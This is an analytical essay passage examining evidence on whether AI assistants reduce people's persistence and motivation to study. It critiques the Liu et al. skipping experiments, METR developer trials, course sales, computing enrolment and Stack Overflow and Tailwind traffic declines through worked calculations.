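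A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the two groups started out alike, about 48 people in the AI group would have failed without help, and 42 of them stayed in. Suppose those 42 solved only 10% of the test problems and skipped half. The results for the other 143 people would then have been:

solved: (185 × 57% − 42 × 10%) / 143 = 71%

skipped: (185 × 20% − 42 × 50%) / 143 = 11%

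That is almost the same as in the control group. The 10% and the half are guesses, but they show that the exclusion rule alone could have produced nearly the whole difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The blog post *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You "Lazy And Dumb"?* (Health Nerd, 2026) says it makes the experiment "entirely useless", which is about right for measuring the size of the effect.

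### A pretest, and a different task

Experiment 2 fixed this. Its 667 participants tried three easy problems without help before learning their group, and the researchers excluded those who solved none. This time similar shares of the two groups left, about 12% and 13%. The control group also had a panel, which showed worked solutions to the pretest problems and disappeared before the test, so both groups saw their screens change.

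With these corrections, the gap in solve rates shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the controls 77% (p = 0.020). The AI group skipped 10% and the controls 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.239).

For Experiment 3, the researchers switched to reading comprehension, using practice questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each question paired two short texts, and for most questions participants had to say how the people in the second text would respond to the first. The 201 participants answered one question as a pretest, five with either GPT-5 or a panel of general reading tips, and then three with neither. The researchers counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. After exclusions, 168 people remained.

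| Unassisted test | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Control | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Control | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Experiment 3, reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Control | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The last column is 100% minus the other two. It helps show whether skipping accounts for the lower solve rates. The researchers counted skipped problems as unsolved, and Health Nerd argues that skipping explains nearly all of the loss in Experiment 3. But the AI group skipped only seven percentage points more than the controls and solved 13 points fewer, so skipping would explain little more than half of the gap even if they would have solved all the extra problems they skipped. People who had lost the assistant gave up more often and also made more mistakes when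 they answered.

The evidence on skipping is weaker than the evidence on solving. The difference in skip rates was not significant in Experiment 2, the largest of the three, and was clearest in Experiment 3, the smallest. When the researchers checked the Experiment 3 result by leaving out the two lowest-scoring people in the AI group, that group's skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, but the difference from the controls remained significant. Averaging Experiments 2 and 3, with more weight on the more precise result, gives a d of about 0.17 for skipping (95% confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.32), so there probably was a small difference.

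### People who took the answers

At the end of Experiment 2, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant:

| Reported use | People | Solved on the test | Change since pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | −10 points |
| For hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | about 0 |

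Those who took answers also skipped the most, at 13%, compared with 5% for those who took hints. But participants chose how to use the assistant, as in the Trio experiment, so this difference doesn't show that copying answers caused the harm or that hints are harmless.

The 37 people who never used the AI worked through the problems unaided, just as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. AI cannot have caused that difference, because neither group used any. People who choose not to use an available AI are presumably better at fractions or more interested in them, and those who rely on it are probably worse or less interested. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three one-step problems were too easy to separate people who would later differ on harder ones. They also caution that this comparison is not necessarily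 causal, though a few paragraphs later they write that it shows "how reliance on AI negatively impacts persistence".

The randomized comparison allows a better estimate, on one assumption. Suppose the assistant made no difference to people who asked only for hints or never used it. The 61% who took answers must then account for the whole six-point gap between the AI group and the controls:

6 / 0.61 ≈ 10 points

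This is a substantial loss after ten minutes, but much smaller than the 24-point gap between participants who took answers from the AI and those who didn't use it. If asking for hints also did some harm, the loss from taking answers was even smaller.

### Why they might have given up

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that an assistant that finishes every problem in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels slow and tiring. Each problem handed to the assistant could then make the next one feel harder to do alone. The other is that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do, so they give up on problems they could have solved. Both explanations are conjectures, because the paper reports no measure of how long participants expected problems to take or how capable they thought they were.

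Lack of practice is a simpler explanation. The controls had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many people in the AI group had copied answers, and the first test problem was an exact repeat of an earlier one. Less practice would lead to more mistakes, and also to more skipping if people skip what they find difficult, without any change in their patience. This explanation fits Experiment 3 less well. Five questions may have helped the controls get used to the format, but they can add little to a reading ability built up since childhood, and the gap in solving was twice as large in Experiment 3 as in Experiment 2.

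People may also have been annoyed at losing something useful. Health Nerd suspects that effort would dip in the same way if researchers handed out calculators and then took them back. flyingpenguin's *Skinner's AI*, another blog post, compares the result to extinction, the psychological term for the change in behaviour when a reliable reward stops. The panel removed from the control group in Experiment 2 was meant to deal with this, but it contained three worked examples they had already seen, while the AI group lost a tool that could answer everything.

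If annoyance makes people give up, the effect should wear off. Newport (2026), in *The Good Thing About Hard Things*, accepts the main finding but presumes the same people might do much better later, in a setting where AI is clearly not an option. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Lost practice, by contrast, can leave a lasting gap in performance. Hamsa Bastani described a chess-training study to Knowledge at Wharton in which students could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, and the difference in their performance was still there weeks after the training ended.

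Work may also seem duller after people have done an easier version of it. *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article by a different team (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments with more than 3,500 people in which motivation fell and boredom rose when participants went from working with AI to working without it. The tasks included drafting an email and reviewing a subordinate's performance. Fortune (2025) reports that intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake, fell 11% and boredom rose 20%. A similar explanation is that people come to expect immediate answers, but that concerns how long the work seems to take rather than how interesting it feels. An experimenter could separate the two by making the assistant wait a minute before each answer. If people give up because they have got used to speed, they should skip fewer tasks after using a slow assistant.

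The payment probably made skipping more common, because participants received a flat $2.60 or $3.40 and got it sooner if they skipped. Both groups had the same incentive, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. But under flat pay, participants may have skipped out of a slight reluctance that a small bonus for correct answers would have overcome.

The groups' instructions also differed in ways unrelated to AI. In Experiments 2 and 3, the researchers encouraged only the control group to take their time, and in Experiment 2 they also encouraged the controls to use pen and paper. Someone who has already been working on paper is better prepared for three more fraction problems than someone who has been typing into a chat panel. This could account for part of a six-point gap. A repeat of the experiment could easily avoid the problem by giving both groups the same encouragement.

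Health Nerd raises a further possibility, that many controls had ChatGPT open in another window all along. Shen and Tamkin's early pilots had this problem, and Liu and colleagues describe no check such as screen recording. In those pilots cheating would have hidden any harm from AI, but here it would exaggerate it, because the cheats could go on getting correct answers during the test. If AI really had no effect in Experiment 2, both groups would have solved 71% unaided, and 21% of the controls would have had to cheat on every problem to reach 77%:

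0.21 × 100% + 0.79 × 71% = 77%

That is a believable amount of cheating, though the calculation assumes that nobody in the AI group cheated after losing their assistant. The same calculation for Experiment 3 requires 54% of the controls to have cheated, which is much harder to believe. In Experiment 1, a quarter of the controls failed the attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, so many of them were evidently not getting help.

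Newport quotes Brian Christian, one of the paper's authors, as saying "You almost couldn't ask for a clearer story". It is fairly clear that people did worse right after losing the assistant, especially in reading. The reason is much less clear. They may have come to expect immediate answers, but nothing in the three experiments favours that explanation over boredom or annoyance.

### From a skip button to an engineer's motivation

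Liu and colleagues call skipping a measure of motivation and persistence "independent of ability", because a wrong answer carried no penalty and anyone could have tried. But people who have no idea how to divide fractions will also skip, however willing they are to try.

In Experiment 1, most of the AI group skipped nothing, while a minority stopped doing the task altogether, which also suggests something other than a general loss of patience. The average and spread of the skip rates imply that about half or more of the group's skips came from people who skipped all three test problems. Some of that minority had probably passed the first 12 problems only by copying. Across the three experiments, the AI groups attempted between 80% and 92% of the test problems, although Newport writes that after a short exposure "hard thinking quickly becomes intolerable".

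An engineer like Marit has no skip button at work. If her payment service is charging customers twice and the agent is down, she will keep looking for the fault, because it is her job and other people are waiting. Usually the agent is available, and giving up means handing it the problem after two minutes instead of 20. These experiments did not measure that choice, because participants could not hand off the test problems. Some engineers do avoid unaided work when they can. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that developers declined to join a study because they did not want to work without AI.

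Pressing the skip button is more like giving up during private study. If Marit opens a book on Rust and closes it at the first hard exercise, nobody will know or mind. But she chose Rust and expects to use it, whereas the participants had no particular reason to care about fractions. She also has habits from nine years of work. Ten minutes with a chatbot may be a poor guide to the effect of two years with an agent, because the effect could build up or she could get used to switching between assisted and unassisted work.

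Liu and colleagues leave that question open, though they warn that if the findings hold over longer periods, the effects of daily use "may be profound and difficult to reverse". Rachit Dubey, a co-author, went further in a comment reported in Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains*, warning of a "generation of learners and people who will not know what they're capable of". The experiments lasted a quarter of an hour, so they can't support a forecast about a generation.

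*Persistence Study Results*, the page of an online community project, describes a rerun of the fraction experiment meant to test how easily persistence changes. Before the problems, half of the participants do a short exercise in which they write advice to someone worried about making mistakes and plan what they will do when a problem feels hard. The other half read and write about neutral subjects. If the exercise reduces skipping, then how often people skip on a short task depends a good deal on their mood and the context in which they start it. The project reports skips separately from wrong answers and adds optional bonus problems, which show who carries on when nothing requires it. These bonus problems are closer to Marit's Saturday than a test problem is. But the participants are volunteers with an interest in the subject, and the project's creator calls it "a demonstration, not a serious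 replication".

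## Willingness to study and to work without AI

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of taking the assistant away. Nobody appears to have followed a group of engineers for months and recorded what they learn when no one requires it, which would help show whether they lose the wish to study. The closest evidence is that developers turned down paid work they might have had to do without AI, programmers stopped buying courses, and students chose other degrees. People can make any of these choices without losing motivation, so their reasons matter.

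### Four reasons to study less

When Marit's team moved to Rust, she bought a thick book on the language. A year later she still hasn't opened it.

Engineers may read ahead less because answers have become easy to get. When a gap in an engineer's knowledge could set her back half a day, it made sense to read ahead. Now an AI agent fills most gaps in a minute, so she can wait until she needs something.

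She may also doubt that the skill will stay useful. The book would take her perhaps 60 hours, and if agents are writing all the Rust in two years, she will gain little from those hours.

Alternatively, the work may have become less enjoyable. She used to read such books because she liked writing the programs they made possible, and now she mostly reviews what the agent wrote. In 2025, some of Anthropic's engineers clearly missed writing code, while others did not.

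It's also possible that AI teaches her well enough to replace the book. She might ask the agent to explain ownership, Rust's system for deciding which part of a program controls a piece of memory, and then to set her exercises. She would then be studying as much as ever.

Only the loss of enjoyment is plainly an erosion of motivation. If Marit doubts the skill's future, she has changed her mind about what studying is worth, and she would return to the book if she had a secure job writing Rust by hand. If the agent is teaching her, she has lost nothing by putting the book down. The effect of easy answers is harder to classify. It is sensible not to memorize what she can look up, but if she wants to understand Rust, knows that collecting fixes isn't teaching her, and still stops reading after two pages, she has lost some of the persistence that the laboratory experiments tried to measure.

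If Marit skips the book because she expects agents to do everything, her reason is sensible. But if agents don't end up doing everything, she will be as unable to write Rust alone as someone who skipped the book out of boredom.

### Developers who held tasks back

The most direct evidence on willingness to work without AI comes from METR's second trial of AI coding tools, which ran into trouble because so many developers were unwilling to work without them. In its first trial, in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers, who maintain freely available software, took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time. The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. According to METR (2026), it had 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience, including ten developers from the first trial.

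The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

This design works only if developers submit their tasks whether or not they would mind doing them without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they held some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task they had submitted if it was assigned to the group without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

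Withheld tasks can badly distort the result. Suppose Marit has five tasks. Four of them would take her 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with the agent, and the fifth would take 20 hours by hand and 2 with the agent. Her time with the agent, as a share of her time by hand, would be:

all five tasks: (4 × 4.5 + 2) / (4 × 5 + 20) = 50%

without the fifth: (4 × 4.5) / (4 × 5) = 90%

An agent could halve a developer's total working time on five tasks, but a trial would find a saving of only 10% if she left out the fifth task, where the agent helped most. METR's raw estimates were a saving of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, and neither was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

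The developers' comments partly explain their reluctance. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, and said, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another compared doing too much work without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A third, who wrote "I really like using AI!", was torn about rejoining the study.

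METR attributes the reluctance mainly to developers expecting more help from AI than before, and partly to the lower pay. Bowley (2026) attributes it to dependence in *METR’s developer productivity research*, a blog post on the update, which describes developers as "so reliant on AI that they won't work without it". That description is too strong, because everyone who took part had agreed to do some tasks without AI, and at least half did not report holding any back.

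If developers could no longer stand working without AI, they would avoid it even when AI saved them little time. But METR mostly describes people withholding the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time, as anyone who values their time might. The person who used to take an Uber sounds a little more like someone whose tolerance has dropped, though most people would rather not walk across a city even though they still can.

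Pay makes the refusals harder to interpret. Since METR paid by the hour, a developer who spent 20 hours on a task instead of two would have earned more:

(20 − 2) × $50 = $900

Someone with ten years' experience can probably earn more than that in 18 hours elsewhere, or could use the time to fix other problems in their own project. At the old rate, the extra hours would have paid $2,700, which some of the developers who refused might have accepted.

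Developers' growing reluctance to work without AI over 2025 doesn't settle the question either, because the tools improved while developers were getting used to them. An experimenter could separate these two effects by choosing a task on which AI saves a known amount of time and asking developers how much they would have to be paid for each extra hour of doing it by hand. If the same developers demanded more per hour a year later, for a task with the same saving, their willingness to work without AI would have fallen. METR has suggested paying more and running shorter, more intensive trials, which would help to measure productivity but would not measure this change in willingness.

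METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), didn't require anyone to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. This design avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but it only compares two assistants, so it can't show what people would do without AI.

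METR's trials also concern work, not study. A developer who refuses to spend 20 hours without AI on a task that takes two hours with it may be using the time saved to read a book.

### A course that sold a third as many copies

Sales of programming courses bear more directly on the claim about studying, because people usually buy them by choice. Josh Comeau, who sells online courses to web developers, launched his third, on animation, in late April 2026. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted on July 3, Comeau wrote that it was on track to sell roughly a third as many copies as a typical launch.

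This is one teacher's estimate, and his "typical" is based on only two earlier course launches. Animation may also attract fewer buyers than more basic subjects. But Comeau adds that sales of his two existing courses had fallen significantly from the year before, which the choice of subject can't explain. He writes that the few other course creators he had spoken to were all seeing the same trend, with revenue down by half or more and fewer people engaging with what they publish.

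Comeau thinks there are probably many causes and that AI is the biggest, for two reasons. Many people wonder whether developer jobs will exist in a few months, so they hesitate to spend time and money on new skills. Those who do want to learn can get personal tutoring from a language model, so they have less need of a paid course. He doesn't suggest that his customers have become lazier or enjoy programming less, but he may not know, since people who lose interest seldom write to explain why.

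It would be useful to know how much each reason contributes, because someone taught by a chatbot is still learning, unlike someone who has given up on the profession. Comparing sales of different courses could help separate the reasons. If fear about jobs is the main cause, courses on directing AI agents should be selling well, since those skills seem to have a future. If AI tutoring is the main cause, those courses should be selling poorly too. Comeau's post doesn't include their sales.

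Comeau had tried to answer the fear about jobs when he launched the course. In *The elephant in the room* (2026), he argues that AI multiplies the skill a developer already has. His example is Matt Perry, who wrote several well-known animation libraries. Perry set out to close 60 reported issues in the first quarter of 2026 and closed 160 with AI's help. People with little experience, by contrast, often get a first version running and then cannot get any further.

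If Comeau is right, developers who stop studying because of AI are making a mistake, since studying has become more valuable. But he was selling a course in the same newsletter. Perry's example supports the claim that expertise is useful now better than the claim that someone who starts learning in 2026 will catch up before agents improve again. Judging by the sales figures, it seems many readers either were not persuaded or agreed but chose to learn from a chatbot.

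### Fewer computing students

University enrolment is a better test of the fear about jobs, because a chatbot can replace some teaching but can't award a degree. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published on October 29, compares enrolment in the United States in fall 2026 with the previous fall:

| Students enrolled | Computer and information science | Health |
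|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Undergraduates, two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate students | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose by 0.6%. Young people were evidently still willing to study, and more of them chose health.

The figures are preliminary. Palmer and Knott (2026), in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, note that only about 46% of institutions had submitted data, covering nearly eight million students, and that final numbers are due in January. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) gives losses over two years of 18.4% for undergraduate and 27.1% for graduate computing programmes. The graduate figure doesn't quite fit the National Student Clearinghouse's final count for fall 2025, which was a drop of 14.0%. Together with this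 year's 10.4%, that comes to:

1 − (0.860 × 0.896) = 23%

The difference may just reflect which institutions had reported, but it is a reason to treat the two-year totals as approximate.

The graduate figures are also the weaker evidence about motivation. Many graduate students come from abroad, and Business Standard reports that new foreign enrolment across all subjects fell by 17% in fall 2025, while the government was restricting immigration. New limits on loans to graduate students also took effect this year. The Clearinghouse's Matthew Holsapple told Michigan Public (2026) in January that the earlier decline in computing was due partly to fewer international students and partly to AI.

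For American undergraduates, the job market is the most obvious explanation. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) puts unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1%. Philosophy and art history graduates are now more likely to have a job. AI is only part of the cause. Advertisements for software jobs on Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and the unusually large classes that enrolled during the boom are now competing for the remaining jobs.

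Enrolment has also followed the job market before. Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science* reports that it dipped in the late 1980s and after the dot-com crash, and recovered both times. Language models could not have reduced students' motivation in either period. Jacob Light, an economist at the Hoover Institution, analyzed more than 50 million course sections and found the first fall in computer-science enrolment in about two decades. According to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*, he calls the fall a warning sign and not proof that AI is responsible.

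Enrollment in some computer science departments is falling from a high level. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the University of Tennessee's main campus had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015 and 672 in 2024. The number then fell 17% to 555, still nearly twice the 2015 figure. If people who enrolled mainly for the salary are the first to leave, the remaining students may, on average, be more interested in the subject than those of 2024. The drop is sharper at Carleton College, which has 73 computer science majors in the final year and 34 in the year below.

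Students from other majors are filling computing classes. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that the number of new computer science majors at Northwestern University has begun to shrink, but the department is so busy teaching other students that it wants to hire three more professors. Some of this demand comes from new rules, such as Purdue University's AI graduation requirement, rather than from curiosity. A psychology student who minors in AI will also learn much less programming than a computer science major.

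The fall in enrolment is fairly good evidence that young people doubt the future of programming as a career, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI makes people less willing to study. These students were also not yet engineers, though their doubts could still add to the eventual shortage of senior engineers that Hochstein warns about.

### Users who say they learn more

Some survey evidence points the other way. Anthropic (2026) began surveying Claude users about their work in April, and matched their answers with records of their usage in May and June. Of about 9,700 respondents, 68% said they learned more with AI, and 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable.

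Anthropic invited a random sample of its users and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. Those who chose to answer may differ from the rest, and someone who had tried Claude, learned nothing and given up would not be in the sample. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematical occupations, 23% worked in management, and only 12% were women. The 68% therefore describes regular users, most of whom are not engineers. Most of the Bangladeshi developers whom Jahan and colleagues surveyed also said AI had significantly helped them learn, which suggests that the result is not limited to Anthropic's customers.

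Anthropic calculated the share of each person's sessions in which they handed Claude a task with little further input. Heavy delegators were about as likely as everyone else to report learning more. They were also more likely to think AI was raising the value of their skills, and to expect it to improve their pay and the meaning they found in their work over the next year. If delegating generally made work duller and skills feel pointless, heavy delegators should have been less optimistic than everyone else.

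Enthusiasm could explain some of this, since people who like AI may both delegate more and give more positive answers. Anthropic tried to account for this by adjusting for how long each person had used Claude, and the pattern barely changed. But length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm, since long-time users may be disillusioned and newer ones delighted.

The flat line for learning need not conflict with the Trio experiment, in which people who handed over all the coding did poorly on the quiz. A person who delegates 80% of their sessions can learn a great deal in the other 20%, and may have more time for them. Heavy delegators may be learning other things, such as how to write a specification or what agents tend to get wrong. They may also be mistaken about how much they are learning. The Trio participants had some sense of what they had just missed, but Anthropic's respondents had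 to compare how much they had learned over months with how much they would have learned without AI, which is much harder to judge. Anthropic warns that skills can erode while someone reports learning more, and that its data do not rule this out.

The survey result makes it less likely that people who study fewer books and courses have stopped learning, but it is weaker evidence that AI teaches them the same material. Comeau's objection to learning from ChatGPT is that it "only works when you know what questions to ask". His course borrows several techniques from game programming that most web developers have never heard of, so they wouldn't think to ask about them. Marit can ask her agent why the Rust compiler rejected a line of code, and she will probably get a clearer answer than her book would give. But the compiler rejects only some kinds of mistake. Her book may have a chapter on designing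 a service so that two requests can't leave each other waiting forever, but she would have no reason to ask her agent about that until the payment service hangs.

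## Stack Overflow and the Tailwind documentation

Marit's agent answers only what she asks. Engineers used to look things up by searching the web, comparing answers on question sites and opening the official documentation, and they came across a lot of other material along the way. Records from those sites show how much this has changed, but they measure reading only indirectly.

### Looking things up, before and after

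Suppose it is 2019 and Marit's payment service stops with a message that it has run out of database connections. She pastes the message into a search engine and opens the first few results, mostly Stack Overflow threads. In one thread, the most popular answer is to allow more connections, but a commenter warns that this only delays the failure if the program never returns the connections it borrows. A second answer shows how to return them and notes that the command changed in version 3. Marit checks the new command in the official documentation, where she notices a setting she didn't know about that closes idle connections automatically.

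Today she gives the message to her agent, which finds the line that fails to return a connection and corrects it. She gets the answer and perhaps a short explanation, but she no longer reads the answers that would not have worked for her, the comments explaining why, other people's accounts of similar faults, or the documentation surrounding the part she needed. One engineer Anthropic interviewed in 2025 thought this seemingly irrelevant reading had helped them understand whole systems.

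Some of that text also helped readers judge an answer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, points out that a thread had a date, dissenting comments and warnings that a solution no longer worked, and stayed public for the next person with the same problem. An agent's answer stays in one engineer's chat history, so five teammates may ask the same question and get five slightly different answers.

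Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer quoted in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*, used to visit Stack Overflow ten times a day. When he searches now, he usually reads only Google's AI summary. If he does click through, it is mostly to GitHub Issues, where a library's developers discuss its faults. He also mentioned official documentation, but corrected himself and said he pastes it into the AI "instead of reading through it myself".

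Engineers did not always read so thoroughly before AI assistants. A commenter on Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) asked why anyone preferred the site to the manual, which is usually more accurate. Many engineers already used Stack Overflow to skip the documentation, and someone in a hurry could copy the top answer without reading the comments. An engineer who worked that way has lost much less reading to AI assistants than Marit, who read carefully in 2019.

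### From 207,000 questions a month to fewer than 1,000

Stack Overflow's decline is easiest to see in the number of new questions. Anyone can count them with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's database, but published counts for the same month often disagree. PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, reported one set in August 2026, and Cornelißen reported another in late October:

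| Month | PPC Land, August 2026 | Cornelißen, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | – | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | 40 (first days only) | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | – | 969 |

Some of the confusion comes from counts for incomplete months. The 40 questions for August 2026 cover only a few days, so a chart that includes them shows a false drop at the end. Cornelißen's October figure of 808 runs only through October 24. At the same rate, the full month would total about 1,040.

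The Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so the count for any month shrinks as moderators and users remove posts. The count for July 2026 was 1,442 in early August, 1,304 a week later in Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), and 1,175 in late October, a loss of 19% in under three months. Deletion would explain why tianpan.co's *Stack Overflow Questions Hit Near-Zero (3,862 in December)*, a forum post, gives a higher figure for December 2025 than PPC Land does.

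Counts taken soon after a month ends can therefore suggest a recovery that didn't happen. PPC Land found 34% more questions in July 2026 than in June, but users and moderators had already had an extra month to delete questions from June. By late October, July's count was only 9% above PPC Land's figure for June. The same bias makes the long decline look slightly smaller than it is, because people have had 12 years to delete questions from 2014.

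Deletion can't explain why Cornelißen's later counts for December 2025 and June 2026 are higher than PPC Land's. His article may combine counts taken on different dates, but he doesn't say so. Other figures in the press are out of date. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reported in July that questions had fallen nearly 76% since ChatGPT's release. That matches the decline as of 2024, but by September 2026 questions had fallen 99%.

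None of these disagreements changes the overall decline in Stack Overflow questions, from about 6,700 a day in March 2014 to about 32 now.

### Why people stopped asking

The number of questions was falling long before ChatGPT, although the date the decline began depends on the measure. Monthly questions peaked in March 2014, but yearly totals peaked in 2016 and stayed above two million until 2017. They then fell to 1.76 million in 2019, rose briefly in 2020, and dropped to 1.34 million in 2022. In the month of ChatGPT's release, questions were 47% below the peak.

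Many developers blame the moderators for Stack Overflow's decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the decline to 2014, when the site made it easier to close questions quickly. The writer stopped asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. Competition also mattered. Gergely Orosz's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* notes that around 2020 developers began joining programming groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking was easier.

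Saturation is another plausible cause, though it is harder to test. The site holds roughly 24 million questions. Someone learning Python in 2010 may have had to ask how to reverse a string, but by 2018 the answer was already on the site. Saturation is also hard to separate from moderation, because moderators close a question as a duplicate when they judge that it has already been answered. Saturation matters for the claim about reading because it would reduce the number of new questions without reducing the number of readers.

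These older causes fit a slow decline much better than a collapse. Between 2020 and 2022, yearly questions fell by about 15% a year. If they had kept falling at that rate from November 2022 to September 2026, a period of 3.8 years, the monthly number would have been:

109,000 × 0.85^3.8 ≈ 59,000

The actual number was 969. AI is the obvious explanation for most of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because a shrinking question site also drives people away. Orosz describes a cycle in which fewer questions leave the content out of date, so fewer visitors arrive from search engines. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that a moderators' strike in 2023 also disrupted the series. The strike was itself about AI-generated content.

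*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) was the best early attempt to isolate ChatGPT's effect. It compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT, and two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then poor at. A holiday or slump that affected all five sites equally would not distort the comparison.

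Stack Overflow's posts, counting both questions and answers, fell from around 60,000 a week to 40,000 within six months. Suppose posts on the other sites had fallen by 11% in the same period. The fall relative to those sites would then be:

1 − (40,000 / 60,000) / 0.89 = 25%

The 11% figure is invented, but 25% is the study's estimate for the end of April 2023. The average over the six months was 15%, and for questions alone it was 10%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

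The fall was larger for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, on which ChatGPT had the most training material. Unfriendly moderation would not obviously produce that pattern. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. They did not extend the comparison beyond May 2023, because by then language models were spreading in Russia and China and improving at mathematics. Their method therefore can't show how much of the later collapse is due to AI.

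Visits to Stack Overflow are a better measure of reading than posts are. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used estimates of daily traffic to the 1,000 most popular websites to predict how many visitors Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT. They based the prediction on a combination of other sites whose traffic had closely tracked Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT's release. By March 2023, Stack Overflow was getting about a million fewer visitors a day than predicted, a shortfall equal to 12% of its earlier traffic. Posting in comparable Reddit communities did not decline, which Burtch and colleagues attribute to the stronger social ties there.

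That estimate is more than three years old, and later traffic figures have to be interpreted carefully. Stack Overflow has disputed a widely shared graph of its traffic, saying that privacy changes had altered how it counted visits. The number of questions posted is a poor substitute for traffic data, because people can keep reading a thread for a decade, and Marit may have read hundreds of threads for every question she posted.

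Studies disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts still asking questions were increasingly old ones, which suggests that newcomers were leaving. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time posters fell by only 8% relative to the comparison sites, while posts by people with one to 100 earlier posts fell by about 22%. The results may differ partly because Burtch and colleagues measured experience by the age of the account, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured it by the number of posts. The News International describes a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were leaving at an increasing rate.

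If the people who write good answers leave, engineers who still want to read such answers won't be able to. A library released in 2026 may have no thread where several experienced people disagree about how to use it.

### The Tailwind documentation

Tailwind is a free framework for styling web pages. Tailwind Labs, the small company that maintains it, sells ready-made page designs and components, and developers learn about these products mainly through the documentation. In January 2026 the company's chief executive, Adam Wathan, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that traffic to the documentation was down about 40% from early 2023, although Tailwind was growing faster than ever. Revenue was down close to 80%. The company had just laid off three of its four engineers, as Wathan explains in Tighten's podcast interview *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*.

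The fall in traffic is better evidence on reading than Stack Overflow's question count. It concerns visits to documentation, and Tailwind had not become less popular. Wathan doesn't say how much use has grown, but if it had doubled, visits per unit of use would have fallen by 70%:

1 − 0.60 / 2 = 70%

But Tailwind's use can grow without more people needing its documentation. Wathan says AI tools all produce code that uses Tailwind, so some newer users may never have chosen it and may never write it by hand. Comparing traffic with early 2023 may also overstate AI's effect. In another interview, *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?* on Startups for the Rest of Us, Wathan says developers were still discovering Tailwind or switching to it at that time, whereas the market now seems saturated. Beginners need documentation more than people with three years' experience,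 so traffic might have fallen somewhat even without AI.

The layoffs are much weaker evidence that engineers have stopped reading. If the company had earned as much per visit as before, a 40% fall in traffic would have cut revenue by 40%. Instead, revenue per visit fell to about a third of its earlier level:

0.20 / 0.60 = 33%

Wathan says AI hurt sales not only by drawing readers away from the documentation but also by generating designs that developers used to buy. He also mentions free competitors and the business's reliance on one-time purchases, which required a steady supply of new customers. He calls AI a big part of the explanation, but not necessarily all of it.

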